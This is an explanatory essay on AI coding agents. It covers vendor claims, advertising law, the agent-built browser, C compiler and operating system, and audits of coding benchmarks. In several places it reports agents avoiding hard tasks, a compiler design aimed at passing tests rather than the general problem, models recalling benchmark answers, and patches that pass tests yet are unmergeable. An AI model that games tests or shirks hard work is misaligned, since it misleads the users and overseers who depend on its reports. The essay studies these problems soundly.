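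When OpenAI launched Codex in May 2025, it told users that it was still essential to review all agent-generated code by hand before integrating and running it. That year Anthropic published a guide to how its own teams used Claude Code. One team recommended letting the agent try the whole task first, and reported that this worked about a third of the time. When it failed, they guided the agent step by step.

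Trying a single prompt first can be worthwhile even if it works only one time in three. Suppose guiding the agent through a task takes an hour, while writing one prompt and checking the result takes five minutes. Trying the single prompt first takes five minutes every time and another hour in two cases out of three, for an average of 45 minutes instead of 60. The saving depends on the five-minute check being good enough to tell success from failure, because otherwise the user would accept the failed attempts too.

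Both documents are from 2025, and agents have improved greatly since. Anthropic's closest current equivalent is the prompting guide for Fable 5.2, where the company warns that on long tasks the model "sometimes ends a turn before the work is done". It may finish with a list of what remains, offer to continue, or stop at an ordinary obstacle such as a timeout. This happens more often at low and medium effort. Anthropic suggests adding a standing instruction that begins "Please avoid stopping while you still owe work the user asked for."

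Developers can see these early stops because the agent reports that work remains. The guide also has a section for developers whose agent repeats existing code instead of merging it, which would leave the billing program with three copies of its end-of-month rule. Anthropic doesn't say in the guide how often either problem occurs.

Anthropic's position looks more modest in the guide than on the product page. On the product page, Anthropic says Fable 5.2 "takes on ambiguous problems for days". In the guide, it recommends particular effort settings for long unattended runs and tells developers to test changes in effort against their own evaluations. The two are compatible, because a model can work for days on one problem and stop too early on the next. But a manager choosing a product is likely to see the product page, while the developer who has to make it work will need the guide.

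OpenAI includes more of its caution in the sales material. It promises businesses that they can put AI to work "from day one, without extensive preparation or engineering work". Further down the page, it describes settings that can require a person's approval before consequential actions, and suggests that teams start with a limited configuration and expand access over time. It also leaves enterprise access to the model off by default at launch.

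This kind of approval is different from the review that OpenAI called essential in 2025. An approval setting can stop an agent from deleting a customer database, but approving an action doesn't involve reading the code. The business page doesn't repeat the earlier advice to review everything, but OpenAI's December 2024 terms of use still say users must evaluate output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate, before they use or share it.

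People who write about working with agents give the same advice for existing software and explain why. Osmani (2026), in *Brownfield Agentic Engineering*, discusses codebases in use for so long that the code no longer fully describes how the system behaves. Other teams may depend on undocumented behavior. Osmani warns that an unsupervised agent in such a codebase may produce something that "works" but has the wrong design and brittle tests. Anthropic advertises Fable 5.2 for large shared codebases, and the model's "strong architectural judgment" may reduce this problem.

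### Customers who cannot read code

Only customers who can read code can follow advice to review it. Anthropic wrote its prompting guide for developers, who know what a system prompt is and can change one. App builders such as Lovable and Replit also sell to people who don't program. These customers describe an app in a chat window and can publish it from the same service. Staff at these companies write most of the instructions the underlying model receives, so the person relying on the app may never see a warning from the model's developer.

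A one-prompt claim means something different to developers than to other users. When Google told developers that Gemini 3 could make an app from a single prompt, many of them could open the code and see what was missing. A small-company owner who gets the same promise from an app-building tool can click through the app but can't see whether it protects the customer list. Checking the output is sound advice for both, but only the developer can do it fully.

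An app builder could make up for some of this by running security checks before publication, creating test accounts to see whether one customer can view another's data, or refusing to publish an app that takes payments until a programmer has looked at it. Non-programmers can also test an app's behaviour without reading code, although this won't reveal a security hole. The billing company's owner, for example, knows the rule about charge dates better than any engineer, and can enter a customer who joined on 31 January and check the next three charges.

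### Which claims need proof

Advertising law in the United States and Britain treats vague praise differently from factual claims. The US Federal Trade Commission requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they publish it. They need no proof for "puffery", which is praise so general or exaggerated that reasonable customers wouldn't take it as fact. A regulator could test whether a product makes "a fully interactive app with a single prompt", but "a new standard for professional work" is probably puffery.

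Context can turn puffery into a factual claim. In *Pizza Hut v. Papa John's* (2000), a US appeals court held that the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery on its own, but became a misleading statement of fact once Papa John's used it alongside advertisements comparing its sauce and dough with Pizza Hut's. Pizza Hut still lost because it hadn't shown that the claim affected what customers bought. By the same reasoning, "the world's best model for complex work" might need no proof on its own, but it looks more like a factual claim next to benchmark results.

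These rules also apply to customer quotations. Under the FTC's guides on endorsements, an advertiser can't use a customer's words to make a claim that it couldn't support if it made the claim directly. If the quotation describes an unusually good result, and readers would take it as typical, the advertiser should disclose what customers can generally expect. "It feels like working with another staff-level engineer" is mostly opinion, while "It built our billing system from one prompt" would be a claim about performance.

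Britain's Advertising Standards Authority applies a similar distinction. Its code allows obvious exaggeration that doesn't mislead, and requires documentary evidence for claims that people are likely to take as objective. Small print may clarify a claim but not contradict it. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for misleading consumers. Separate regulations cover advertising to businesses, so a company that buys a coding agent doesn't have the same protection as a hobbyist who buys it.

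The FTC's case against DoNotPay shows how the agency might approach a coding agent. DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", a phrase much like "the first AI software engineer". In 2024, the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer, and DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. The FTC treated the slogan as a claim that the product could do a lawyer's job, even though it sounds like puffery.

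In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, the company had developed the tool for academic writing, and independent testing found it was 53% accurate on general text. A coding company would run a similar risk if it advertised a success rate from short, well-specified tasks as the rate customers should expect on their own software.

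## Large programs built by agents: a browser, a compiler and an operating system

Three projects from 2026 are the best public evidence that agents can build large software on their own. In January the coding startup Cursor announced a web browser written by its agents. In February Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, published a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run. In November Anthropic showed a prototype operating system. Agents wrote the code in all three, but none was built by one user giving one agent one prompt.

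The table gives the published figures, with a dash where the makers' accounts or the launch coverage have none.

| | Browser | Compiler | Operating system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Build a web browser from scratch | Build a C compiler from scratch that can compile Linux | Build a prototype operating system from an empty folder |
| Agents | Hundreds at once | 16 | Over 1,000 |
| Time | Close to a week | Two weeks | Eight days |
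| Lines of code | Over 1 million | 100,000 | – |
| Cost | – (trillions of tokens) | Just under $20,000 | – |
| Result | Shows web pages, with visible faults | Compiles Linux and other large programs | Starts on a laptop and connects to a network |

### Cursor's browser

A browser has to read a page's code, work out where each word and picture goes, and draw the result. Cursor first gave the job of building one to a single agent, which couldn't do it, according to Plushcap's summary of Cursor's post *Towards self-driving codebases*. Cursor's earlier post, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, describes the problems that came with adding more agents. At first, all the agents had equal status and claimed tasks by locking them. Many held their locks too long, and twenty agents did about as much work as two or three. The agents also tended to avoid the difficult parts.

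A hierarchy of agents worked better. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Willison, 2026) describes planners and sub-planners that create tasks, and workers that carry them out. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decides whether the project is complete, so the user doesn't have to look at the result and ask for more. Wilson Lin, the engineer behind the browser, told Willison in an interview that about 2,000 agents were running at the peak (*Wilson Lin on FastRender*, 2026).

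Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, said on X that the browser "kind of works" and that the agents had run for a week without human intervention. The post had over 6 million views, according to *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026). Truell's claim about human intervention covers only that week, not the earlier attempts in which people at Cursor worked out how to organise the agents.

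Cursor had published the code, and other programmers found that its automatic build checks were failing and that it had no instructions for building the browser. Cursor soon fixed both problems. Willison then followed the new instructions on a Mac and got a working window. Google's home page looked mostly right, but the buttons had the wrong style, a huge plus sign floated near one of them, and the name on the browser tab was garbled. He was impressed anyway, and took the glitches as a sign that the agents hadn't just wrapped an existing browser engine. Willison had predicted that somebody would build a full browser mostly with AI by 2029, and now thought he might have been off by three years.

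Critics also objected to the words "from scratch", because the browser used existing libraries, including the Servo browser project's code for reading web pages. Lin replied that the agents had chosen the libraries themselves. He also defended the broken builds, saying that if every change had to compile before an agent could submit it, thousands of agents would spend much of their time waiting for one another. Cursor therefore tolerated a small, steady number of errors that other agents would soon fix. This is sensible for an experiment, but anyone who downloads the code on a given day may get a version that doesn't build.

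### Anthropic's C compiler

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* is the most detailed of the three accounts. He asked for a compiler that used no outside code, was compatible with the widely used compiler GCC, could compile the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), and could produce instructions for several kinds of processor. He specified parts of the internal design but not how to build them.

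Carlini used a simple harness that ran each agent in a loop, starting a new session whenever the last one ended. Each agent's standing instructions were to break the problem into small pieces, track them and continue until the result was perfect. Sixteen agents worked in separate containers (isolated environments on a computer) and copied their changes to a shared project. Each agent claimed a task by writing a small text file, which worked much like the locks that had failed at Cursor. No agent was in charge, though some had special jobs, such as merging duplicate code or criticising the design.

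Carlini put most of his own effort into the tests. He found existing test suites for compilers, wrote scripts that tried to build well-known programs, and added new tests when he saw the agents making mistakes. Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones, so he set up automatic checks to block such changes. The "Almost" in the title of InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) is accurate, because although Carlini didn't review each change, he watched the run and fixed the process when it went wrong.

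His most important repair came when the agents reached the Linux kernel. Until then they could each work on a different failing test, but the kernel is one huge program that either starts or doesn't. All sixteen agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini solved this by using GCC to find out which files were causing trouble. Suppose the new compiler mishandles one file in 1,000:

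1. The harness compiles a random 500 files with GCC and the other 500 with the new compiler.
2. If the kernel works, the bad file is among the 500 that GCC compiled. If the kernel breaks, it is among the others.
3. The harness splits the suspect half again and repeats the test. After about ten rounds, one file is left.

Each agent could start with a different random selection, so the agents found different bugs and could work in parallel again. Some bugs appeared only when the new compiler compiled two particular files together, and finding these required a further search.

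The finished compiler could build Linux for three processor families, as well as several major databases and the game *Doom*. It passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. The agents produced 140 million tokens for 100,000 lines of code, or 1,400 tokens per line. A line of code is usually ten or fifteen tokens long, so about 99% of the output was reasoning, commands, notes and code that the agents later replaced.

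Carlini also listed what didn't work. One early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs requires a piece of code no larger than 32 kilobytes. The new compiler's version was over 60 kilobytes, so GCC compiled this stage instead. The compiler also had no assembler or linker of its own, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a program that can run. The agents had only begun to build these, and their versions were still somewhat buggy. Carlini used GCC's in the demonstration video. Programs built with the new compiler ran more slowly than those built with GCC, even with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these limitations but only partly succeeded, because fixes and new features often broke something else.

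These were the limits of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, but models had been improving quickly. Carlini had given earlier models the same project. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5's compiler passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program. Newer models may well overcome the obstacles that stopped Opus 4.6.

Outsiders mostly agreed with Carlini's description. Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler system and the Swift programming language, reviewed the code. According to Willison's summary of the review in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), Lattner was generally impressed and compared the result to a competent textbook compiler, but he thought some of the design was aimed at passing tests rather than solving the general problem. This is a risk whenever tests are used to measure progress. The compiler could build Linux on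 Carlini's setup, but one of the first complaints on the project's public page was that it failed on "hello world", the traditional first program for beginners, because it couldn't find the standard C files on that user's computer.

Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026) raised two further objections. The first was to the term "clean-room implementation", which Carlini used because the agents had no internet access. In software, the term usually means that the people writing the new program have never seen the old one, and the model had almost certainly read the source code of GCC and other compilers in training. The second was that the $20,000 leaves out Carlini's own work and the decades other people spent on the tests and on GCC. Both objections are fair, though neither changes what the agents produced. They matter most to someone who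 wants a program with no close public equivalent.

### Anthropic's operating system

The operating system is the newest and most ambitious project, and the public knows the least about it. According to Punto Informatico's *Claude Fable 5.2 progetta un sistema operativo completo*, an Anthropic engineer asked Claude Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system. Starting from an empty folder, the model directed over 1,000 agents, which spent eight days writing, testing and reviewing code. The system has its own kernel, drivers for the disk, keyboard and network, permanent file storage, windows, a login screen and an installer. Deutscher also mentions a sidebar for talking to Claude.

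Neither article describes the harness or includes the wording of the assignment, which could have been a sentence or a fifty-page design. On the same day, however, Anthropic staff published *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026), which describes another 1,000-agent project, to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A lead agent and 999 helpers each had a separate virtual machine without internet access, and they used a shared database to claim tasks and exchange notes. The harness reminded the lead agent 19 times how much time was left and encouraged it to continue. In earlier trials with 100 agents on one machine, the team had to stop or restart more than half the runs because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. The operating system project may have used a different arrangement, but any team of that size needs something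 similar to keep agents from repeating or undoing one another's work.

The Fermat project also gives a rough idea of the cost. It used about 2 billion output tokens in 28.7 hours, which would cost a customer $80,000 at Fable 5.2's list price of $40 per million. Eight days of output at the same pace would cost about $535,000, plus the price of everything the agents read. The real figure could be much lower, since agents produce little while they wait for a program to build or a test to finish.

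An earlier Fermat proof by Anthropic's agents ran to 13 million lines, and the new proof of the same theorem is a seventh as long. Line count is therefore a poor measure of how much a team of agents has achieved, and this also applies to the browser's million lines.

The video of the operating system shows that it starts and that its main parts work together, which is remarkable after eight days. It doesn't show whether files survive a power cut, somebody could get past the login screen, or the system runs on other laptop models. Outsiders found the browser's failing builds and the compiler's "hello world" problem because they could try the code themselves. The launch coverage doesn't report any outsiders testing the operating system this way.

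### Why ready-made tests matter so much

An agent can work alone for days only if automated checks catch its mistakes. For a C compiler, almost everything needed for those checks already exists. A written standard defines what C programs mean, and test suites contain thousands of small programs with known results. When neither settles a question, the agent can compile the same program with GCC and compare the results. Carlini warns that the tests must be nearly perfect, because otherwise the agent "will solve the wrong problem".

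The Fermat proof is an even better fit because the agents wrote it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step and rejects any that are wrong. People still had to state the theorem correctly, and the team gave the agents 59 intermediate milestones and 47 smaller results from the earlier proof.

Browsers have many of the same advantages. Public standards describe how pages should behave, and browser makers share large collections of tests, which Willison calls "the cheat code" for a project like Cursor's. An agent can also compare how a page looks in its own browser and in an existing one. But a browser has to display millions of pages that don't follow the standards, and a small visual difference may be a serious fault or harmless. The badly styled Google buttons were obvious to Willison, but they remained in the version he built.

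Specifications and tests cover an operating system less completely. Network protocols and disk formats have precise specifications, and an agent can start the system in a simulated computer to see whether it crashes. But no standard defines how the login screen should look or how the windows should behave. This hardly matters in a prototype, where almost any reasonable choice will do. A company that wanted to run its existing programs on the new system would have much stricter requirements, which the agents would have to discover.

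An ordinary business application usually has the least to check against. Nobody has published a standard for the billing company's charge dates, and no other billing program follows exactly the same rules. According to Ars Technica, programmers often find it harder to decide what the tests should be than to write code that passes them. If the owner spends perhaps an hour listing ten customers, including one who joined on 31 January, with the correct charges for a year, the agent has something to check its work against.

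Replacing an old program is easier, because the old program can serve as a reference, as GCC did for Carlini. If the billing company wants the same program in a new programming language, an agent can run both versions on last year's customers and compare every charge. This may be why Anthropic and Cursor both chose migrations as examples. Cursor's agents took over three weeks to move part of its own product from one interface library to another, adding 266,000 lines and removing 193,000. When Cursor published its account, it was still testing the result but thought it could merge the change. This example is more relevant than a new browser to a company with existing software. However, matching the old program's output would also preserve its mistakes, so a faithful copy of the billing program would still crash for everyone who joined on 31 January.

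### What someone with one prompt and one agent can expect

The three projects show that agents can keep a very large program coherent enough to run. Many programmers would have doubted this before 2026, and critics who still say that agents can only produce small demonstrations are wrong. But each project is a single published success, so they don't show how often such attempts succeed. The makers also had harnesses that restarted agents or divided up the work, and budgets that few individual users would approve for an experiment.

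Ordinary users do get some of this ability. Mollick (2026), in *What it feels like to work with Mythos*, reports that Claude Fable 5 worked for up to a dozen hours on specifications several pages long. A person with a clear idea and a few spare hours can also now get a playable game, but each of the games Mollick had it make needed a couple of prompts after the first, some as simple as "make it better". The first prompts were vague, such as a request for the card game *Balatro* "but for the game of coin flips".

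Agents are also working with less human help. In September 2026, dozens of agents took 11 days to produce the Fermat proof, directed by a researcher and using a platform designed for mathematics. Two months later, Martin and colleagues repeated it in little more than a day with general-purpose tools and no researcher steering the work, although the agents started with some results from the first attempt. If coding products include this kind of harness, a single prompt could start a project that today requires an expert to set up. Users would still have to supply the requirements that only they know.

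Carlini's experimental harness let agents run commands without asking permission, which is risky on a personal computer because a mistaken command could delete the owner's files. He tells readers to use it only in a container, never on their actual machine. One of his agents accidentally shut down the program that was running its loop, which did no lasting damage in the container.

### Supporting a program after it works

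All three programs were experiments rather than products. Lin didn't intend the browser to compete with Chrome, Carlini says his compiler can't yet replace a real one, and Anthropic's engineer asked for a prototype. A company that released the browser would have to fix security holes for years, often within days of learning about them. It would also have to keep up with changes to web standards and respond to users whose bank's website didn't load.

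Breunig says most of the pain comes in the last 10% of product development and in support, and he compares free code to a free puppy. He knows many teams that use agent-written code in real products, but they also test, review and support it. Agents can do part of that work too, such as investigating a bug report, writing the fix and running the tests overnight.

Near the end of Carlini's compiler project, his agents began to break old features as they added new ones. This matters more for a product than for a prototype, because a prototype can stop changing once the demonstration works, but a product changes for as long as people use it. Newer models may handle this better. Anthropic could test this by giving agents the operating system again in a year, asking for twenty new features, and counting how many of the old ones still work. The billing company faces the same risk on a smaller scale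 when it adds quarterly plans, except that its customers will notice the mistakes first. If 1% of 10,000 customers get the wrong bill, a hundred people have a reason to complain, and somebody at the company has to understand the program well enough to tell them what happened.

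## What a benchmark score says about finished work

The browser, the compiler and the operating system each worked at least once, on a task their makers had picked. A benchmark gives every agent the same fixed set of tasks and counts how many it completes, so the result also shows how often agents fail. A user with one prompt seems to need this number, though it depends on what counts as completing a task. In the best-known coding benchmark, a task is complete when the agent's code passes a set of tests.

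### How SWE-bench Verified works

SWE-bench appeared in 2023, and a year later Devin resolved about one in seven of the issues it attempted. The benchmark's tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects. Some turned out to be vague or impossible, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, three to a task, and released 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) presents the smaller set as a more reliable measure of whether models can solve real software problems.

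A task goes like this:

1. The benchmark's makers pick an issue, a bug report or feature request on the code-sharing site GitHub, that a programmer has already resolved.
2. The agent receives the text of the issue and a copy of the project's code from just before the fix.
3. The agent works alone and submits a patch, a set of changes to the code.
4. The grading program applies the patch and runs two groups of tests that the agent hasn't seen. Tests in the first group failed on the old code and should now pass. Tests in the second group passed before and should still pass.
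5. If every test passes, the agent has resolved the issue. If even one fails, it gets no credit.

Suppose the billing program were one of these tasks. The issue would be the owner's sentence about customers who joined on 31 January, and the programmer who fixed the crash would have written the hidden tests. If those tests checked only the February charge, the agent's fix would pass, even though it bills the customer on the 28th of every later month.

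The score is the share of tasks an agent passes in one attempt, with no follow-up prompts or editing. A pass doesn't mean a maintainer would accept the code, because no maintainer reads it.

### Why OpenAI stopped using it

*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) explains why the company abandoned a benchmark it had helped create. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks.

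In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. One issue, for example, is a request to change a tool that draws diagrams of code. Its tests load a function named "get_annotation", but that name isn't in the issue, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered things that weren't in the issue. In one case, a programmer working on a mathematics library had fixed three bugs at once. The agent's instructions describe only one of them, but the tests check all three.

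OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. The projects are public, and companies train models on public code. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the issue and the fix, including exact line numbers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning mentioned an option the project added in a later version.

These two faults make a very high score hard to interpret. OpenAI's reviewers found about 82 faulty tasks, leaving 418 of the 500 with no known problem. By June 2026, according to Digital Applied (2026), Claude Fable 5 had solved 475 tasks (95.0%). Even if it solved all 418, it must also have solved at least 57 that the reviewers thought were extremely difficult or impossible. This doesn't prove that Fable had memorised the answers, because a strong model can often guess what a project's developers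 would name a function. But nobody can tell from the score how much was skill. Epoch AI once estimated that only 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed, but its benchmark page, *SWE-bench Verified*, now carries the label "Flawed".

OpenAI recommended a harder test, SWE-bench Pro, in its place. Model scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that test too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. Some had tests so thin that an incomplete fix could pass, which human reviewers judged to be the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks. OpenAI thinks both benchmarks have problems because of how their makers collected the tests. The original programmers wrote these tests to check one specific change, often after a long discussion with colleagues, and never meant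 them to judge every possible solution.

### From passing tests to mergeable code

Better tests would fix some of this, but maintainers also care about things that are hard to test. METR has measured the difference twice.

The first attempt, METR's *Research Update* of August 2025, used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model now long out of date. METR gave it 18 real issues from two large open-source projects that had taken part in its trial of whether AI speeds up experienced developers. The issues had taken people between 20 minutes and four hours, averaging 1.3 hours. The agent passed the original programmers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of the agent's patches and judged that none could be merged as it stood.

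Only four of those 15 patches had passed the tests. The table shows how common each defect was.

| Defect | Patches that passed the tests (4) | Patches that failed (11) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 25% | 100% |
| Too few tests of its own | 100% | 91% |
| Missing or incorrect documentation | 75% | 89% |
| Formatting or type errors | 75% | 73% |
| Other poor code | 50% | 64% |

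The two groups look similar except in the first row. Agents that got the program to work were about as likely to leave out the documentation as agents that failed to, although four patches are too few to be sure.

METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes to make an average patch mergeable, and 26 minutes for one that had passed the tests. Since the original work took about 78 minutes on average, a passing patch could save a developer up to 52 minutes, minus the time spent writing the prompt and checking the result. That is quite good for a draft, but disappointing to a user who expected finished work. METR calls these estimates very rough, and it used a basic harness and two projects with unusually high standards.

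The March 2026 study was larger and better designed, and it found that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the automated tests. Four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects judged 296 patches by five models, along with 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. METR didn't tell them which patches came from an AI. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written patches, so METR treated a 68% acceptance rate as a score of 100%. An agent whose patches were accepted 34% of the time would therefore score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 percentage points below the automated ones.

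Several differences may explain why half the passing patches were acceptable in 2026 and none were in 2025. In 2026, METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, a flaw in every passing patch in 2025. The changes were also far smaller, with human fixes averaging about 17 lines in 2026 and more than 500 in 2025. Most of the models were newer, too.

The relationship between the two kinds of result is simple:

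mergeable share = share that passes the tests × share of those that maintainers would merge

Suppose 80 of 100 patches pass the tests and maintainers would merge half of those, leaving 40 usable patches. If a new model gets 95 patches to pass and maintainers would still merge half, the benchmark score rises by 15 points, but the number of usable patches rises only to about 48. If 80 patches pass again but maintainers would merge three-quarters of them, the score stays the same and the number of usable patches rises to 60.

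The formula assumes that a patch that fails the tests is never mergeable. METR checked this on 27 issues and found one where the tests had rejected a mergeable patch, while OpenAI's audit suggests that this happens more often on the hardest tasks. If 2 of the 20 failing patches were mergeable, the total would rise from 40 to 42. A larger problem for the user is that the benchmark doesn't identify which 40 of the 80 passing patches are mergeable, so somebody has to read all 80.

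### How Cognition grades mergeability

Cognition, which sells Devin, tries to measure directly whether a maintainer would merge an agent's code. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company recruited more than 20 open-source developers to write tasks based on the projects they maintain, and that each spent over 40 hours per task. The developers also wrote the grading criteria. Some criteria are "blockers", and a maintainer would refuse any change that failed one. The rest cover matters such as readability, where a failure lowers the score but doesn't rule out a merge.

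Hidden tests check whether the program works, and commands check that it builds and follows the project's formatting rules. Other checks detect changes to files the agent had no reason to touch. A language model compares the code with the maintainer's written criteria. The grading program also runs the agent's tests on the old, broken code, where they should fail. This check would have caught the 17 speed fixes in *Merged, Not Measured* whose tests passed with or without the fix.

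One task shows how strict a maintainer can be. It required every warning to go through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines the old way. The user sees the same text, but if somebody later changed the function to save warnings to a file, only the first line would be saved. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the solution scored zero. The flaw wouldn't matter in the browser extension that Breunig wrote for personal use.

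Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, released in October 2026, has harder tasks than version 1.1, and its reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average. It also puts more weight on "thoroughness", meaning unstated requirements that an agent could work out. If a bug appears in two places and the prompt mentions one, a thorough agent fixes both. In the billing program, for example, the reminder emails might contain the same faulty date calculation. Cognition argues that models have become very good at following long, careful specifications and that most benchmarks mainly test this. The task descriptions in the first FrontierCode were about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro.

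These are some of the scores on both versions. Anthropic published the 2.0 results for Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon in November, and the others are Cognition's.

| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 41.1% | – |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% |
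| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% |

Fable's 49.1% is an average score, and the share of its solutions that a maintainer would merge is probably higher. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero, and one that clears them all scores up to 100%, depending on the other criteria. The average score is therefore the share of solutions that clear every blocker multiplied by the average score of those solutions. That share can't be lower than 49.1%, and if the solutions that cleared every blocker averaged 80%, it would be about 61%.

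Cognition's standard may also be higher than the one projects apply. In 80% of the tasks, its reference solution differs from the change that the project merged. Cognition's reviewers often found cases that the original programmer had missed, including a security hole in one project. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches, so many experienced programmers would probably also score well below 100% on Cognition's tasks. A human score on the same tasks would make the 49.1% much easier to interpret.

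Cognition benefits commercially if customers believe that writing mergeable code is hard and that Cognition understands it better than anyone. Silas Alberti, who co-wrote the benchmark, also praised GPT-6 Astra in a quotation for OpenAI's launch. But Devin runs on models like these, so low scores don't make it look good. Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models can't train on them, which also prevents outsiders from checking whether the criteria are fair. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page carries the label "Not enough info".

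### The same model on different tasks

Two tests from September 2026 show how much a success rate depends on the choice of tasks. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) reported on the Ruby on Rails website that Claude Fable 5.1 had succeeded in 58 of 63 runs (92%) on tasks in Rails, a popular toolkit for building web applications. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) reported a 38.8% success rate for the same model on tasks from companies' private codebases.

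Specific Labs lists "getting billing right" first among its examples of the work in its tasks. The agent has to find and follow each company's own rules in code that has never been public, so it can't have seen the answer in training. These tasks are much closer to the billing company's situation than work on a well-known open-source project would be. With only ten tasks, though, one or two unusual ones could change the rate a lot.

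The Rails results are just as relevant to somebody starting a conventional web application. They also suggest that retrying helps less than users might hope. The model attempted each of 21 tasks three times and solved 20 at least once. The other task accounts for three of the five failed attempts, so a user with that task could have kept sending the same prompt without success.

Current models also did poorly in a test of work outside programming. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that six models attempted tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

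### What a time horizon means

METR's best-known measure rates models on a scale of human working time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long an expert would need for each task, has the agent attempt the tasks, and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to task length. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve gives a 50% chance of success, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*.

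An agent with a horizon of 40 hours succeeds on half of the tasks that take a person a working week, so it can't be relied on for every task of that length. The 40 hours are the person's working time, and the agent may finish much sooner.

For a higher success rate, the tasks have to be shorter. On the kind of curve that METR uses, the odds of success on a task that takes a person time t are

odds = (T ÷ t)ᵇ

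where T is the 50% horizon and b measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals T, the odds are 1, or one success for every failure. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4, so t must be smaller than T. METR's results for GPT-5 in August 2025, as reported by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. This gives b a value of about 0.8, and the same curve reaches 90% at roughly nine minutes.

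Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months. If Astra's curve has the same shape as GPT-5's, a 40-hour horizon at 50% success corresponds to about seven hours at 80% and under three hours at 90%. These two figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that a user who can accept one failure in five may now be able to hand over a day's work, up from less than half an hour a year earlier.

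Forecasters have tended to underestimate AI capabilities. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, already thought this prediction was much too conservative by March, when METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at around 12 hours.

But the exact numbers are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge it. In January, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. It has since added longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, warns that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

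Human time is also an imperfect guide to how difficult a task is for an agent. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. Difficulty for the models hardly increased with task length between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose steadily after that. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller achievement than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The finding also makes the nine-minute figure for GPT-5 doubtful, because if a nine-minute task is nearly as hard for a model as a 25-minute one, choosing the shorter task won't raise the success rate by much.

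The grading method also affects a model's measured horizon. In its March study, METR estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at about 50 minutes when tests decided what counted as success and about 8 minutes when maintainers did.

In the November update, METR also tried tasks that no program can grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, describes one in which models had to design new tests of AI systems. METR's researchers found none of the tests useful. Designing such tests is specialised work, but it has something in common with choosing what a billing program's tests should check, which the owner of the billing company needs help with.

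### Should benchmarks include the user?

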